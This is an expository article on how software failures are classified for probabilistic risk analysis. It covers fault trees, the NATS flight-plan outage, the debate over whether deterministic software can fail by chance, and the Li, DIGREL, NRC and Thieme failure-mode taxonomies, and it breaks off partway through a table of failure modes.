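# Classifying software failures by function for risk analysis, and extending the classification to machine-learned components

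## What does a risk analysis need to know about software?

Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) is the study of what can go wrong in a technical system, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. It was developed mainly for hardware failures, such as seized pumps and stuck valves, and to some extent for errors by the people who operate the hardware. The nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas industries use it to keep public risk below an acceptable level. Software now controls much of the equipment in such plants, and in aircraft, cars and ships, but analysts often overlook it or assume it does not fail, as Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues observed in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* (2020).

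To include software, a risk analysis needs a list of the ways software can fail, at a level of detail that matches its lists of pump failures and human errors. One way to build the list is to sort failures by what goes wrong with the output or execution of a program's functions, such as producing no value, a wrong value, or a late value. Whether that can work depends on how a risk analysis uses the list and on what kind of event a software failure is.

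### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The usual starting point is a definition from the nuclear field. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a table in which each line holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes both the probability and the consequences, from qualitative assessment, whose result can be an adjective such as "small".

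No such table is ever complete, as critics of an early reactor study pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of. This line also gets a probability, which can be estimated partly from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet.

They also distinguish frequency from probability. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and can in principle be measured. A *probability* in their sense is a number that expresses a state of knowledge, and it applies equally well to an event that can happen only once. The dispute about software depends largely on this difference.

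### Event trees, fault trees and FMEA

Analysts use diagrams to fill in the table. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of basic events that would produce it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to produce the event above it, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Take a protection system that must shut down a reactor when its sensors show a dangerous condition. It has two identical channels, either of which can send the shutdown signal, and one set of breakers that carries the signal out. With invented numbers for each demand, the tree looks like this:

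- The reactor does not shut down (OR)
  - The breakers stick: 0.0001
  - Neither channel sends the signal (AND)
    - Channel A fails: 0.01
    - Channel B fails: 0.01

If the channels fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their failure probabilities, giving 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The OR gate combines that result with the breakers' failure probability, giving 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0001) = 0.00019999, or about 0.0002. Adding the two probabilities gives nearly the same result because they are so small. The system fails on about one demand in 5,000, and the single set of breakers causes about half of those failures.

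An event tree runs the other way, starting from an initiating event, such as a small pipe break that drains coolant, and branching at each safety system into success and failure. Each path through the tree is a scenario. If such breaks happen once in a hundred years and the fault tree gives a probability of 0.0002 that shutdown fails, the path "pipe break, no shutdown" has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.0002, or two in a million per year.

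The third tool, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), works part by part and has no gates. The analyst writes down how each part could fail and traces each failure upward to see whether it ends in a hazard. NASA's software handbook describes FMEA as bottom-up and fault tree analysis as top-down. It recommends FMEA for exposing unstated assumptions, but notes that the work is tedious and that the result is only as good as the analyst's knowledge and the documentation.

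*Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), represents software failure either as a branch point in an event tree or as a basic event in a fault tree. The way the software fails determines where it belongs and what kind of number the analyst needs. If the protection software fails to act when it should, the analyst needs a probability per demand. If it shuts the reactor down for no reason, the shutdown is itself an initiating event, and the analyst needs a frequency per year. The entry "the software fails" is therefore too coarse, even for one program with one job.

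### Fault, cause, mode and effect

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, reconstructs the steps. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, met every international requirement. A European system had added extra waypoints along the route, as it normally does. The UK software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but discarded two candidate exit points because neither appeared in the plan as the airline had filed it. The third candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. That code did appear in the filed plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

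According to the software's data, the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself, so that no corrupt data would reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, went through the same steps and disconnected too. All this took about 20 seconds.

NATS, the air traffic company that operates the system, found in its own investigation that its design requirements had included logic for this situation. The manufacturer had inadvertently left it out of the code. The omission did no harm until a plan arrived with six particular attributes at once. The four terms that risk analysts use apply as follows.

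| Term | Meaning | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the product, active or not | The logic missing from the code |
| Failure cause | The circumstances that lead to the failure | The missing logic, together with a plan that had all six attributes |
| Failure mode | The manner in which the item fails | The exit-finding function gave a wrong waypoint |
| Failure effect | The consequence, inside or outside the item | Both processors disconnected; capacity fell from about 800 plans an hour to about 60 |

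The effects went much further than the last row. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and the review panel estimated the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS recorded no safety incidents. An analyst studying collision risk would therefore count the shutdown as a safeguard that worked, while one studying delay risk would count it as the failure, because they are measuring different kinds of damage from the same scenario.

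The table also applies to only one level of description. If we describe the whole processor instead of its exit-finding function, the failure mode becomes "no output" and the wrong waypoint becomes part of the cause. Thieme and colleagues concede that a clean separation of mode, cause and effect "is difficult to achieve", and they keep to the level of functions partly for that reason. Definitions of failure mode also differ between documents. The one in NASA's handbook begins with the type of defect that contributes to a failure, which is close to a cause, while NRC uses the term for the way software fails as seen from its output. A list of "software failure modes" from one document can therefore be a list of causes by the definitions of another.

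Failures also spread in two ways that a fault tree must distinguish. In a *common-cause failure*, two or more items fail directly from one shared cause. The two flight-plan processors failed this way, because each received the same plan and had the same gap in its logic, and the first did nothing to damage the second. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one item causes the next to fail. For example, a broken sensor sends a false reading, a working program computes a false command from it, and a valve closes that should have stayed open.

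The failure probabilities at an AND gate cannot simply be multiplied when the failures share a cause. In the reactor example, both channels might run the same program, which fails on one demand in a thousand, in addition to the hardware failures already counted. An analyst who treats the program as a separate risk in each channel gets a total of about 0.00022 for "no shutdown", only slightly more than before. But the program fails in both channels at once, so the probability that neither sends a signal is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, and the total is about 0.0012. That is more than five times the mistaken figure, and software accounts for more than four-fifths of it. For this reason the Brookhaven team assumed that identical channels with the same software fail together whenever they receive the same inputs. They called the assumption conservative, and possibly too conservative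 where the channels run different programs.

### Why software strains the method

Hardware risk analysis relies on wear and variation between units. Pumps age, no two are quite alike, and an engineer who has observed a thousand of them can predict how many will fail next year. Software has neither property. In the words of NASA's handbook, it "doesn't wear out and break"; it either works or is already broken without anyone knowing. Its faults are present from the start or introduced by a later update. According to Thieme and colleagues, software has no time-dependent failure rate and fails mainly through design and coding errors.

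Software also fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, so a second copy of a program, given the same input in the same state, doesn't provide the backup that a spare pump does. By NATS's count, the system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since it entered service in September 2018, with no delays before that August morning. An analyst who took this to mean that each processor had a one in 15 million chance of failing per plan, and who treated the two as independent, would have put the chance of losing both on one plan at about one in 225 trillion. In fact, once the first processor had failed on the August plan, the second was certain to fail too.

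The last difficulty is that software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident. Thieme and colleagues point to incidents on space missions and in marine control systems in which the software worked correctly and reliably. An output that is right in general can be wrong in a particular situation. For example, if a ship's control program holds the ordered course to the metre while another vessel lies on that course, no test of its code would show a failure, but a risk analysis must still include the collision.

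A single software reliability figure is of little use for risk analysis if it comes without the conditions under which it was obtained. Thieme and colleagues go further and conclude that methods for assessing software reliability are of little use in general, because they count the bugs that developers have removed and ignore context. That conclusion is too broad, because the Brookhaven report proposed a method that does account for context. It would test protection software separately for each kind of accident, with inputs from a simulation of the plant.

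### Can a fixed program fail by chance?

A PRA needs a probability for every basic event, but some engineers hold that no such number exists for software. They argue that a program can do only one thing given its starting state and inputs. Either it has a fault that those inputs trigger or it doesn't, so giving it a "failure rate" treats logic like a light bulb. Broster (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for system safety engineers, took a moderate version of this view. Broster wrote that people can define software so well that it shows no random behaviour at all, though this gets harder in practice as programs grow.

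Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, agreed that the behaviour of software is not probabilistic but drew a different conclusion. They attributed its apparent randomness to the inputs and to the application and environment in which the program runs. A failure occurs when the program runs in a context its designers did not prepare it for, which they called an "error-forcing context". Their method uses event trees, fault trees and a directed graph of how information flows through the software to search for the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to produce the failure. The uncertain event in the risk analysis is then the occurrence of those conditions. The flight-plan failure fits this description exactly, because the program was certain to fail when six attributes were present together, and any smaller combination of them was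 harmless.

In *What Is S/W Assurance?*, Rushby makes the same argument from aircraft certification. A bug that causes a failure is certain to do so again in similar circumstances, but those circumstances occur at random. Because the environment is unavoidably uncertain, safety goals for the whole aircraft are probabilities, and so are the software requirements derived from them. For flight control, the probability of failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

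The NRC had already sponsored work on modelling digital systems when it took up this question. On a recommendation from its advisory committee on reactor safety, it asked Brookhaven in 2008 to gather specialists in software reliability and PRA from around the world. Their workshop was to find a "philosophical basis" for including software failures. The statement that came out of it, in 2009, begins with a concession: "Software failure is basically a deterministic process." The experts then said that nobody knows enough to account for all the variables in that process, and that this is why analysts model it with probabilities. They also agreed on four propositions:

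1. Software fails.
2. One can treat the occurrence of its failures probabilistically.
3. Software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful.
4. They can go into reliability models of digital systems.

Leading specialists at the workshop found the practice coherent, but the workshop did not show that anyone could produce a trustworthy number. In 2013 the NRC still saw no consensus method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems.

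The arguments here are of two kinds, which match Kaplan and Garrick's two meanings of probability. Garrett, Apostolakis and Rushby argue from frequency, meaning the share of many demands on the program in which a triggering input occurs. The Brookhaven statement is based on knowledge, as is UCLA's *Risk Assessment of Autonomous System Control Software*, which says that PRA can express the uncertainty about faults that remain after testing. The argument from knowledge holds even for a program that will run only once, but it leaves more room for opinion, since two analysts who know different things can defend different probabilities.

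Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) give the fullest reply to the objectors in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. They mainly argue that a deterministic process can still be unpredictable. A pseudo-random number generator always gives the same output for the same input, yet it is designed so that nobody can foresee that output. Some simple formulas, applied repeatedly to their own results, magnify the smallest rounding error until the final value cannot be predicted.

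They then show that the randomness can come from the inputs alone. Each input on which a program could run can be given a fixed mark, 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it fails. If the inputs arrive according to some probability distribution, the program's probability of failure is the probability that an arriving input is marked 0, even if nothing inside the program is random. Similarly, a physicist who knew a die's exact position, speed and spin at release, and the movement of the air, could compute which face will land up, but a gambler who knows only the rough range of those quantities is right to bet at one in six.

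Real machines are also less deterministic than the objection assumes. According to Ladkin and colleagues, determinism would require, among other things, hardware without intermittent faults, no stored data that persists between runs, no connected clocks, and no race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They attribute the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine to a race condition.

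This answers the strong form of the objection, but part of it still holds. Ladkin and colleagues themselves say that calling the odds a physical property of the die is a stretch, like treating a road accident as a tendency of the cars involved. Likewise, a software failure probability describes a program together with the stream of inputs it receives, so the probability changes when the stream changes, even if the code stays the same.

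The Brookhaven report therefore distinguishes two terms that other authors mix. The *context* is the plant state that the accident scenario sets, such as a small loss of coolant. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the software's inputs, and each context has its own. Suppose a program mishandles one rare pattern of sensor readings. If that pattern occurs once in a million demands in one kind of accident and once in a hundred in another, the program's failure probabilities in the two differ by a factor of ten thousand. An average over all demands could hide the higher probability, which is the only one large enough to cause concern.

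It also explains how Garrett and Apostolakis can treat failure as certain in the wrong context while the Brookhaven team assigns it a probability. An error-forcing context includes every relevant condition, while "small loss of coolant" leaves some unspecified, and the probability accounts for those. Estimating that probability is a separate problem, and it is hard for failures as rare as Rushby's aircraft standard requires.

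### Components without written rules

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the program and specified what it should do. For a learned component, engineers instead choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure fits those numbers to a collection of examples, the training data. A system that detects pedestrians in camera images therefore contains no line of code that defines a pedestrian, and when it misses one, the cause may be a gap in the training data rather than a coding error. Thieme and colleagues mention such a case once, a classification algorithm that does not detect an object. They call it a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. Their classification describes functions by what they must do, not by how programmers coded them, which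 gives some reason to think that it could extend to learned components. But it also requires analysts to say what the right output would have been and to separate a failure from its cause. It is unclear whether a classification built for written code can cover failures that come from training data and learned behaviour, and still let analysts trace a failed function to an accident and estimate the accident's probability.

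## How did earlier schemes classify software failures?

Thieme and colleagues took most of their failure modes from eight earlier lists, published between 2002 and 2014. Two of those lists came from risk analysis. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote one to include software in the event trees and fault trees of an ordinary PRA, and an international group of nuclear specialists wrote the other for reactor protection systems. NRC staff compared eleven sets of digital failure modes to see whether any could support a safety review.

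### Failures inside a function and failures from outside it

Li (2004), in *Integrating Software into PRA (Probabilistic Risk Analysis)*, argued that analysts left software out of PRA because they did not understand how it fails. Li wanted to add software to the usual diagrams, which first required a list of failure modes. Li, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating software into PRA*, published the list as a taxonomy with defined categories.

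The classification has two main branches. Functional failure modes belong to the function itself, to a set of functions, or to a required attribute of a function. The four types of external failure modes arise where the function depends on something else. The examples below are for an invented function that compares a reactor's coolant pressure with a limit and triggers a shutdown when the pressure is too low.

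| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The function does not do what it should | The program skips the comparison or uses the wrong limit |
| External: timing | The function runs at the wrong time | The comparison finishes after the deadline |
| External: input/output | Data enter or leave with the wrong value or at the wrong time | The pressure reading arrives as zero |
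| External: multiple interaction | Parts that exchange information do not share a common language | The sensor unit and the program read the same message differently |
| External: support | Hardware resources or the physical environment let the function down | The processor overheats |

Timing appears twice here, once as its own type and once within input/output. An analyst could file a late pressure reading under either and would need a rule for choosing.

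The split between inside and outside suits the method the taxonomy was meant to support. *Integrating software into PRA* (2005), an earlier article with the same main title, presented the method as a test-based approach, and Zhu (2005), in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, lists its seven steps. The analyst finds the events in the accident scenarios that software controls or supports, names the functions involved and adds them to the diagrams. For each function in each scenario, they then identify the possible inputs, estimate their probabilities, test the software, and use the results to calculate the probabilities of the possible outputs. Tests can show how the function responds to a given input, but the frequency of bad inputs depends on the sensors and programs that supply them, so it needs a separate estimate.

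Zhu also found four limits to the method. It needs source code, so analysts can't use it while the software is still being designed. It tests whole software components, which may be too coarse for some studies. The analyst has to identify the risk scenarios, inputs and outputs by hand. Each function also needs its own operational profile in each scenario, which is slow and expensive to obtain for a complex system. All four limits concern the method, and an analyst could use the list of failure modes without it.

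Li and colleagues carried out a validation of the taxonomy, and Li's thesis applied the wider framework to a case study. *A Study of Software Input Failure Propagation Mechanisms*, a dissertation supervised by Carol Smidts, who co-wrote the taxonomy, gives the most concrete figure from this research. It attributes 57.4% of the failures during software development for major aerospace systems to inputs and outputs, and names the Mars Polar Lander among the accidents that began with such failures. If that share is typical, a PRA that modelled only failures inside functions would miss more than half of them. But developers presumably fixed many of these failures before launch, so the figure is a poor guide to how finished software fails. It also doesn't show whether two analysts would put the same failure in the same category, which matters a great deal for counting failures by category.

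### A scheme for reactor protection systems

A task group called DIGREL wrote the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015). The group began by collecting the lists that nuclear regulators, research institutes and power companies already used. Of the 18 software lists it received, six simply named software as a source of common-cause failure. Nuclear PRAs were no more detailed. They typically had a single software event that disabled all identical processing units at once.

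In the more detailed lists the group noticed two kinds of entry. Some described what happened to the function, such as "failure to actuate". Others had the cause built in, such as "frozen sensor". The group called these functional and structural failure modes and decided that a taxonomy must have room for both. It arranged them on five levels:

1. **System:** the complete protection system.
2. **Division:** a physically and electrically separate part of the system. The group's invented example system has four divisions.
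3. **Unit:** equipment with one general job, such as processing sensor data, voting on the results or carrying messages.
4. **Module:** a part of a unit, such as a processor board or an operating system.
5. **Basic component:** a single element, such as a memory chip.

The effect of a failure at one level becomes the failure mode at the level above. For example, if a module stops, the unit that contains it may give no output, which is then the unit's failure mode.

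To follow a failure upward, the analyst uses what the group calls a failure model. It has four elements: the location of the fault, the failure mode, the "uncovering situation" (how the failure comes to light) and the effect, both locally and at the end of the chain. The group did not try to list every failure mode on the lower levels, because there are too many combinations of location and trigger. Instead it sorted the effects into four categories, which it considers exhaustive:

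- **Ordered fatal failure:** the part stops, and its outputs go to preset values.
- **Haphazard fatal failure:** the part stops, and its outputs are unpredictable.
- **Non-fatal failure with implausible behaviour:** the part keeps running, and its results are evidently wrong.
- **Non-fatal failure with plausible behaviour:** the part keeps running, and its wrong results look right.

A fatal failure can be less serious than a non-fatal one because it can be detected sooner. A watchdog, a timer that reacts when a processor stops responding, detects a dead unit quickly, but a wrong pressure reading within the normal range can go unnoticed for much longer. The model therefore includes the uncovering situation, which is how a failure is discovered. Automatic monitoring may detect it at once, a periodic test may find it weeks later, it may trigger an unneeded safety action, or it may stay hidden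 until a real emergency.

Suppose a software fault sends the operating system of one processing unit into an infinite loop. The following analysis uses the group's definitions and examples.

| Level | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| Basic component | Nothing, because the group lists only hardware here |
| Module | The operating system hangs and gives no output, which is a fatal failure |
| Unit | All functions of the unit stop, and the watchdog detects it |
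| Division | One set of results is missing, and the voting logic takes this into account |
| System | No effect: the shutdown signal still goes out when the plant needs it |

The last row holds only if the loop occurs in one place, but all the processing units in the example system run the same operating system. A trigger that reaches every division, such as an unusual burst of data, could hang them all at once. The reactor would then stop for no reason if the units' preset output is "shut down", or keep running when it should stop if the preset output is "no action".

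The only two failure modes at the system level are spurious actuation and failure on demand. The group counts a late signal as no signal, because the deadline is part of the function.

The infinite loop also helps explain why the group separates hardware from software only on the two lowest levels. A PRA of the whole plant has to model whether the shutdown signal arrives. If it doesn't, the consequences for the reactor are the same whether a chip or a program failed, so the group describes failures on the top three levels by function alone. The analyst also doesn't have to work out how software spread over many redundant machines maps onto each piece of hardware. The distinction becomes useful on the module level, because a broken board affects one unit while a fault in a shared operating system can affect all of them.

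In practice, the separation goes no deeper than modules. The group found no agreement on what counts as a basic component of software, so it left software out of the lowest level.

At the module level, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's scheme lets the analyst treat the functional requirements of each application as a module with its own faults, separate from hardware and software. Operating experience had shown that such faults are "not very unlikely". The analyst can therefore classify failures in which software correctly follows a wrong specification, which an inventory of boards and programs would miss.

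The scheme covers only reactor protection systems. It leaves out control systems, which adjust a plant continuously, as well as networks and programmable logic chips. It also excludes failures of sensors and actuators, and offers no method for estimating software failure probabilities. The group demonstrated the scheme on the invented example system and wrote that further research must establish whether the approach is applicable and useful. The scheme was a proposal that experts had discussed at length but tested little on real designs.

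### The NRC's comparison of eleven lists

The NRC needed a complete list of failure modes, which is more demanding than a framework for PRA. When a company applying for a licence submits an FMEA of its digital safety system, reviewers have to judge whether the analysis has overlooked a dangerous condition, and they could check it against such a list. In 2008 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned that digital failure modes were not well understood, and the commissioners asked for a progress report.

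For the NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*, staff interviewed specialists from fields that included aviation, spaceflight and medical devices, brought a group of them together for two days, and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found eleven sets of failure modes. As a reference they chose a set of four from joint work with IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute:

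- The module does not perform its function at the required time.
- It does not perform its function with the correct value.
- It performs an unwanted function.
- It interferes with another module.

The staff then tried to match every entry in the other ten sets to one of these four. Several entries did not fit, including outputs that fluctuate or work only intermittently. Others described a cause, such as a conflict over resources, but little of the resulting behaviour. An interim version of the DIGREL list had seven entries, which the staff reduced to four.

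Even the absence of any output was hard to classify. The staff matched "no function" in one set to timing failures and "failure to actuate" in another to value failures. They classified "task crash" as a timing failure in their text but as a value failure in their table. Either choice is defensible, because a signal that never comes has missed its deadline, and a shutdown line that stays at zero has the wrong value. But if plant operators recorded their failures this way, the totals would depend on who filled in the form. The DIGREL group had tried to avoid that problem by requiring each failure mode to belong to only one class on each level.

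From the eleven sets, the NRC staff assembled a new one with nine modes:

1. No output on demand
2. Output without demand
3. Wrong output value
4. Output at the wrong time
5. Output that lasts too long or not long enough
6. Intermittent output
7. Fluttering output, which fluctuates rapidly
8. Interference with another system
9. Byzantine behaviour, in which one part of a distributed system acts arbitrarily and disrupts the whole

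The staff admitted that the fifth to eighth modes could count as special cases of the first four, but kept them separate because the consequences or the ways to recover could differ. For example, a rapidly fluctuating command may damage a pump motor in a way that a steady wrong command would not.

The staff judged this set more informative than any of the eleven, and useful for designing a system or diagnosing why its performance has degraded. They also concluded that it may not be suitable for determining how safe a system is. A particular system might have failure modes missing from the list, or might never show some of those on it. It could also behave dangerously without any failure. Michael Holloway of NASA told them that with a moderately complex system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". Three other experts also thought a complete list unlikely.

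These conclusions rest on expert judgement, since the staff did not measure how many real failures fall outside the nine modes. Their caution had some practical support, as the US power industry had started its own research into other methods because plants saw unexpected behaviour from digital systems even after extensive FMEAs. The staff also examined six versions of FMEA adapted to software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them. The most encouraging result came from South Korea, where researchers analysed one small, critical software module and found a defect that testing and formal verification had missed. They did not claim that the technique would scale to the systems the NRC has to license.

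After this, the NRC decided not to look for more failure modes itself. It turned to broader hazard analysis, which also covers harmful interactions between parts that all work as specified.

### Causes, modes and effects in one list

The NRC staff had objected to individual entries that described causes. Thieme and colleagues generalized this objection, arguing that the earlier lists mix levels of analysis. Some entries describe the code or the computer, others a function's output, and others the whole program.

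| Entry | An earlier use | Classification by Thieme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Li and colleagues list it as a failure mode | Cause: it explains why a function fails |
| Wrong value | All eight lists have failure modes related to value | Mode: it describes how the function fails |
| Crash | The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists it as a failure mode of modules | Effect: it describes what happens to the whole program |

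In a deadlock, two tasks each wait for the other to release a resource, so neither can continue. Suppose this happens on one demand in 10,000. The function that should send the shutdown signal then returns nothing, and the program hangs. An analyst with a mixed list might enter "deadlock", "no output" and "program hangs" as three basic events under an OR gate, each with a probability of 0.0001. The total would be about 0.0003, three times the true figure, because the analyst counted one failure three times. The mixed list would also confuse the remedies, since a programmer prevents a deadlock by changing how tasks share resources, while a watchdog deals with a hung program whatever the cause.

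Thieme and colleagues count 170 entries across the eight lists and judge 121 of them relevant to software functions. They kept 19 of Li's 31 entries and 22 of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 37. These figures depend on their own definitions, so another team could classify the entries differently. They also describe deadlock, along with processor and memory failures, as a failure of the computing hardware, which is odd because a deadlock can occur on a computer that works perfectly. Their decision to remove deadlock is still justified, because it is a cause at the level of functions.

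The criticism is fair for lists that never state their level, but it applies less to the DIGREL scheme. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that DIGREL was the only one of the eight schemes to attempt the distinction, but they object that its levels leave some modes ambiguous. In a scheme with levels, however, the same term can be a failure mode at one level and an effect at another without contradiction. "Crash" is a failure mode when the analyst is describing an operating system, and an effect when the analyst is describing one of the functions that made it crash. Double counting occurs when the analyst enters both descriptions in the same fault tree as separate events.

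An analyst who removes "crash" from the list of failure modes still has to consider crashes when tracing how a failed function affects the rest of the system. This is because a crash stops every function in the unit, while a wrong value may affect only one.

### How much detail does a nuclear PRA need?

Nuclear analysts can argue that they don't need long lists of software failure modes. In work for the NRC, Brookhaven National Laboratory used three generic modes: no signal in time, a spurious signal, and adverse effects on other functions or on the operators. It advised that a study's objectives and resources should determine the level of detail. The argument for a short list is strong when a protection system runs identical software in every channel. Whether the program deadlocks, crashes or misses its deadline, no channel sends the signal and the reactor keeps running. Splitting that event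 into five would leave the total probability unchanged, and the analyst would have to estimate five probabilities when even one is hard to justify.

The NRC staff accepted that aerospace and car companies use two or three generic failure modes early in development, but considered so short a list too uninformative for judging the safety of a system with more software and more connections than past experience covers. The two positions are compatible because a PRA analyst can give "software fails to send the signal" a single probability without knowing every way it could happen, while a licensing reviewer is looking for the particular way that the designers missed.

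Whether coarse failure modes are enough also depends on the kind of output. A protection system decides whether to act, and the DIGREL group warned that some of its assumptions may not hold for control systems. A program that steers a ship produces a stream of rudder angles, any of which can be too large, too small, in the wrong direction or a few seconds late. These errors can take the ship to different places, so an analyst who records only "no signal" or "unwanted signal" cannot tell which errors lead to a collision.

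## In what ways can a software function fail?

Thieme and colleagues had autonomous vehicles and ships in mind when they wrote their classification. The programs in these systems produce much more than a yes-or-no signal. The classification lists 28 general ways for a function to fail, in four groups. *Function* failures occur in the work the function does, and *interaction* failures occur in its interactions with other functions, files and equipment. *Timing* failures concern when the output appears, and *value* failures concern what it contains. For each function in a program, the analyst asks which of the 28 failures could happen.

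The scheme began in Thieme (2018), a doctoral thesis on the risks of autonomous marine systems such as crewless ships and underwater robots. Thieme found that existing risk models for these systems covered software and human operators in too little detail.

### Dividing a program into functions

In this scheme, a function is a part of a program that turns inputs into outputs for a stated purpose. The analyst starts from the purpose of the whole program, divides it into a few functions and, if necessary, divides those again. The function descriptions do not depend on the code, so the analyst can start from a requirements document before anyone has written the program.

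The worked example is a display for people who supervise an autonomous remotely operated vehicle, a tethered underwater robot that does much of its work by itself. Such robots inspect and repair oil and gas equipment on the seabed, and can hit structures, other vehicles or the seabed. The display surrounds a picture of the robot with blocks, green where it is safe and red where a collision threatens. The blocks form a "safety envelope", which Hegde, Henriksen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Development of safety envelopes and subsea traffic rules*. When an obstacle comes too close, the display also suggests a manoeuvre. The display only gives advice, and the robot has a separate collision-avoidance system. Doctoral students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wrote the display as a demonstration, in about 1,000 lines of Python.

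At the top level it has five functions:

1. Initialize the display
2. Obtain data
3. Determine the suggested action
4. Prepare the picture
5. Display the information

The program then returns to the second function and repeats the cycle. The "Obtain data" function queries a database twice a second for the robot's position, orientation and operating mode, and for the "collision candidates", the blocks of the envelope where there is a risk of collision.

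For each function the analyst fills in a datasheet. The right-hand column below summarizes the published one for "obtain data".

| Entry | What the analyst writes down | For "obtain data" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the function is to achieve | Request current data and make them available to later functions |
| Inputs | Source, data type, format, range, rate, and any buffer where data wait | Orientation: three angles from 0 to 2π radians. Mode: 0, 1 or 2. Position: three numbers. Collision candidates: up to 64 two-digit codes |
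| Outputs | The same details, with the target instead of the source | Four requests to the database, and the four sets of data for later functions |
| Conditions | What starts the function and what it starts in turn | Starts after "initialize"; starts "determine the suggested action" |
| Process | How inputs become outputs, and in what order | Send the requests, convert the orientation from radians to degrees, store the values |
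| Requirements | Functional ones, such as accuracy, and others, such as speed | Functional: none. Other: ask the database twice a second |
| Constraints | Limits on how programmers can build the function | A working connection to the database |
| Failure detection and correction | Built-in checks, warnings and remedies | A request for data that do not exist brings an error message and no value |

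An analyst can call a value out of range only if a range is stated, and an output late only if there is a required rate or deadline. The datasheet for "obtain data" contains no functional requirements, so it doesn't specify how accurate the position must be. The analysts still listed a position that varies by more than a metre as a failure. They presumably took that limit from their own knowledge of the robot, and other analysts with the same datasheet might have chosen a different one.

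The datasheet also shows where each group of failures occurs: function failures in the process, interaction failures in the links to other functions and to the outside, and value and timing failures in the inputs and outputs. Every function has at least one output, which can be a number, a yes-or-no value or a call to another function.

### How the list was made

Thieme and colleagues searched two databases of technical literature, IEEE Xplore and Scopus, for work on software failure modes and software FMEA. They looked only at publications from 2000 onwards, on the assumption that these would reflect older lists. From the results they chose the eight lists that the classification draws on, and they put three questions to every entry:

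1. Does it fit the definition of a failure mode?
2. If so, does it belong to one of the four groups?
3. If so, does it differ from the failure modes already accepted?

The classification includes only entries that got a yes to all three questions. It excludes memory-address errors, in which a program reads or writes at the wrong place in memory, because they are causes of a function's failure and so get a no on the first question. It excludes deadlock and processor failure for the same reason, and "crash", "abort" and "program stop" because they are effects. It also excludes "wrong task scheduling", which was so general that it covered several different interaction failures.

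The rejection of "Fail to return/complete" as a function failure is harder to defend. This failure appears among the effects on the whole program, yet a single function can fail to return while other parts of the program keep running. This matters little, because an analyst can still record the event as "no value" or as an output that does not come in time.

Under the second question, the authors rejected any entry that fitted none of their four groups, so the finished list is no evidence that the groups cover all failures. The earlier lists also support the groups unevenly. All eight contain value failures, seven contain timing failures, and seven contain interaction failures, but only five cover the function's own processing. The authors kept mainly to published failure modes to preserve other people's experience, and they did not compare the result with a record of failures from operation.

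### The 28 failure modes

The table describes each main failure mode in plain words. The last column gives its refinements, which are more specific versions kept from the earlier lists.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Main refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Omission | The function, or part of it, does not run | |
| Function | Incorrect functionality | The function runs but does not do what it should | |
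| Function | Additional functionality | The function does something extra that nobody specified | |
| Function | No voting | The function does not vote on its inputs, for example to choose between three sensors | |
| Function | Incorrect voting | The function breaks the specified voting rule and gets a wrong result | |
| Function | Failure in failure handling | The program detects a failure but handles it badly | |
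| Interaction | Incorrect call | The wrong function runs next | |
| Interaction | No call | No further function runs | |
| Interaction | No priority | Functions that must run at the same time have no order of priority | |
| Interaction | Incorrect priority | Functions that must run at the same time have the wrong priority | |
| Interaction | Protocol failure | Something goes wrong that is specific to the communication protocol, the rules for exchanging messages | Depend on the protocol |
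| Interaction | Unexpected interaction with input-output boards | The program and a hardware interface affect each other when they should not | |
| Interaction | Failed interaction with a file or database | The program cannot use an outside source of data properly | Wrong or invalid name; missing, empty or already open; wrong format, length or contents; errors in the header or ending |
| Timing | Output at the wrong time | The output does not come when it should, or comes when nobody needs it | Too early, too late, spurious, out of sequence, not in time |
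| Timing | Wrong output rate | Repeated outputs come at the wrong pace | Too fast, too slow, inconsistent, desynchronized |
| Timing | Wrong duration | The output is available for the wrong length of time | Too long, too short |
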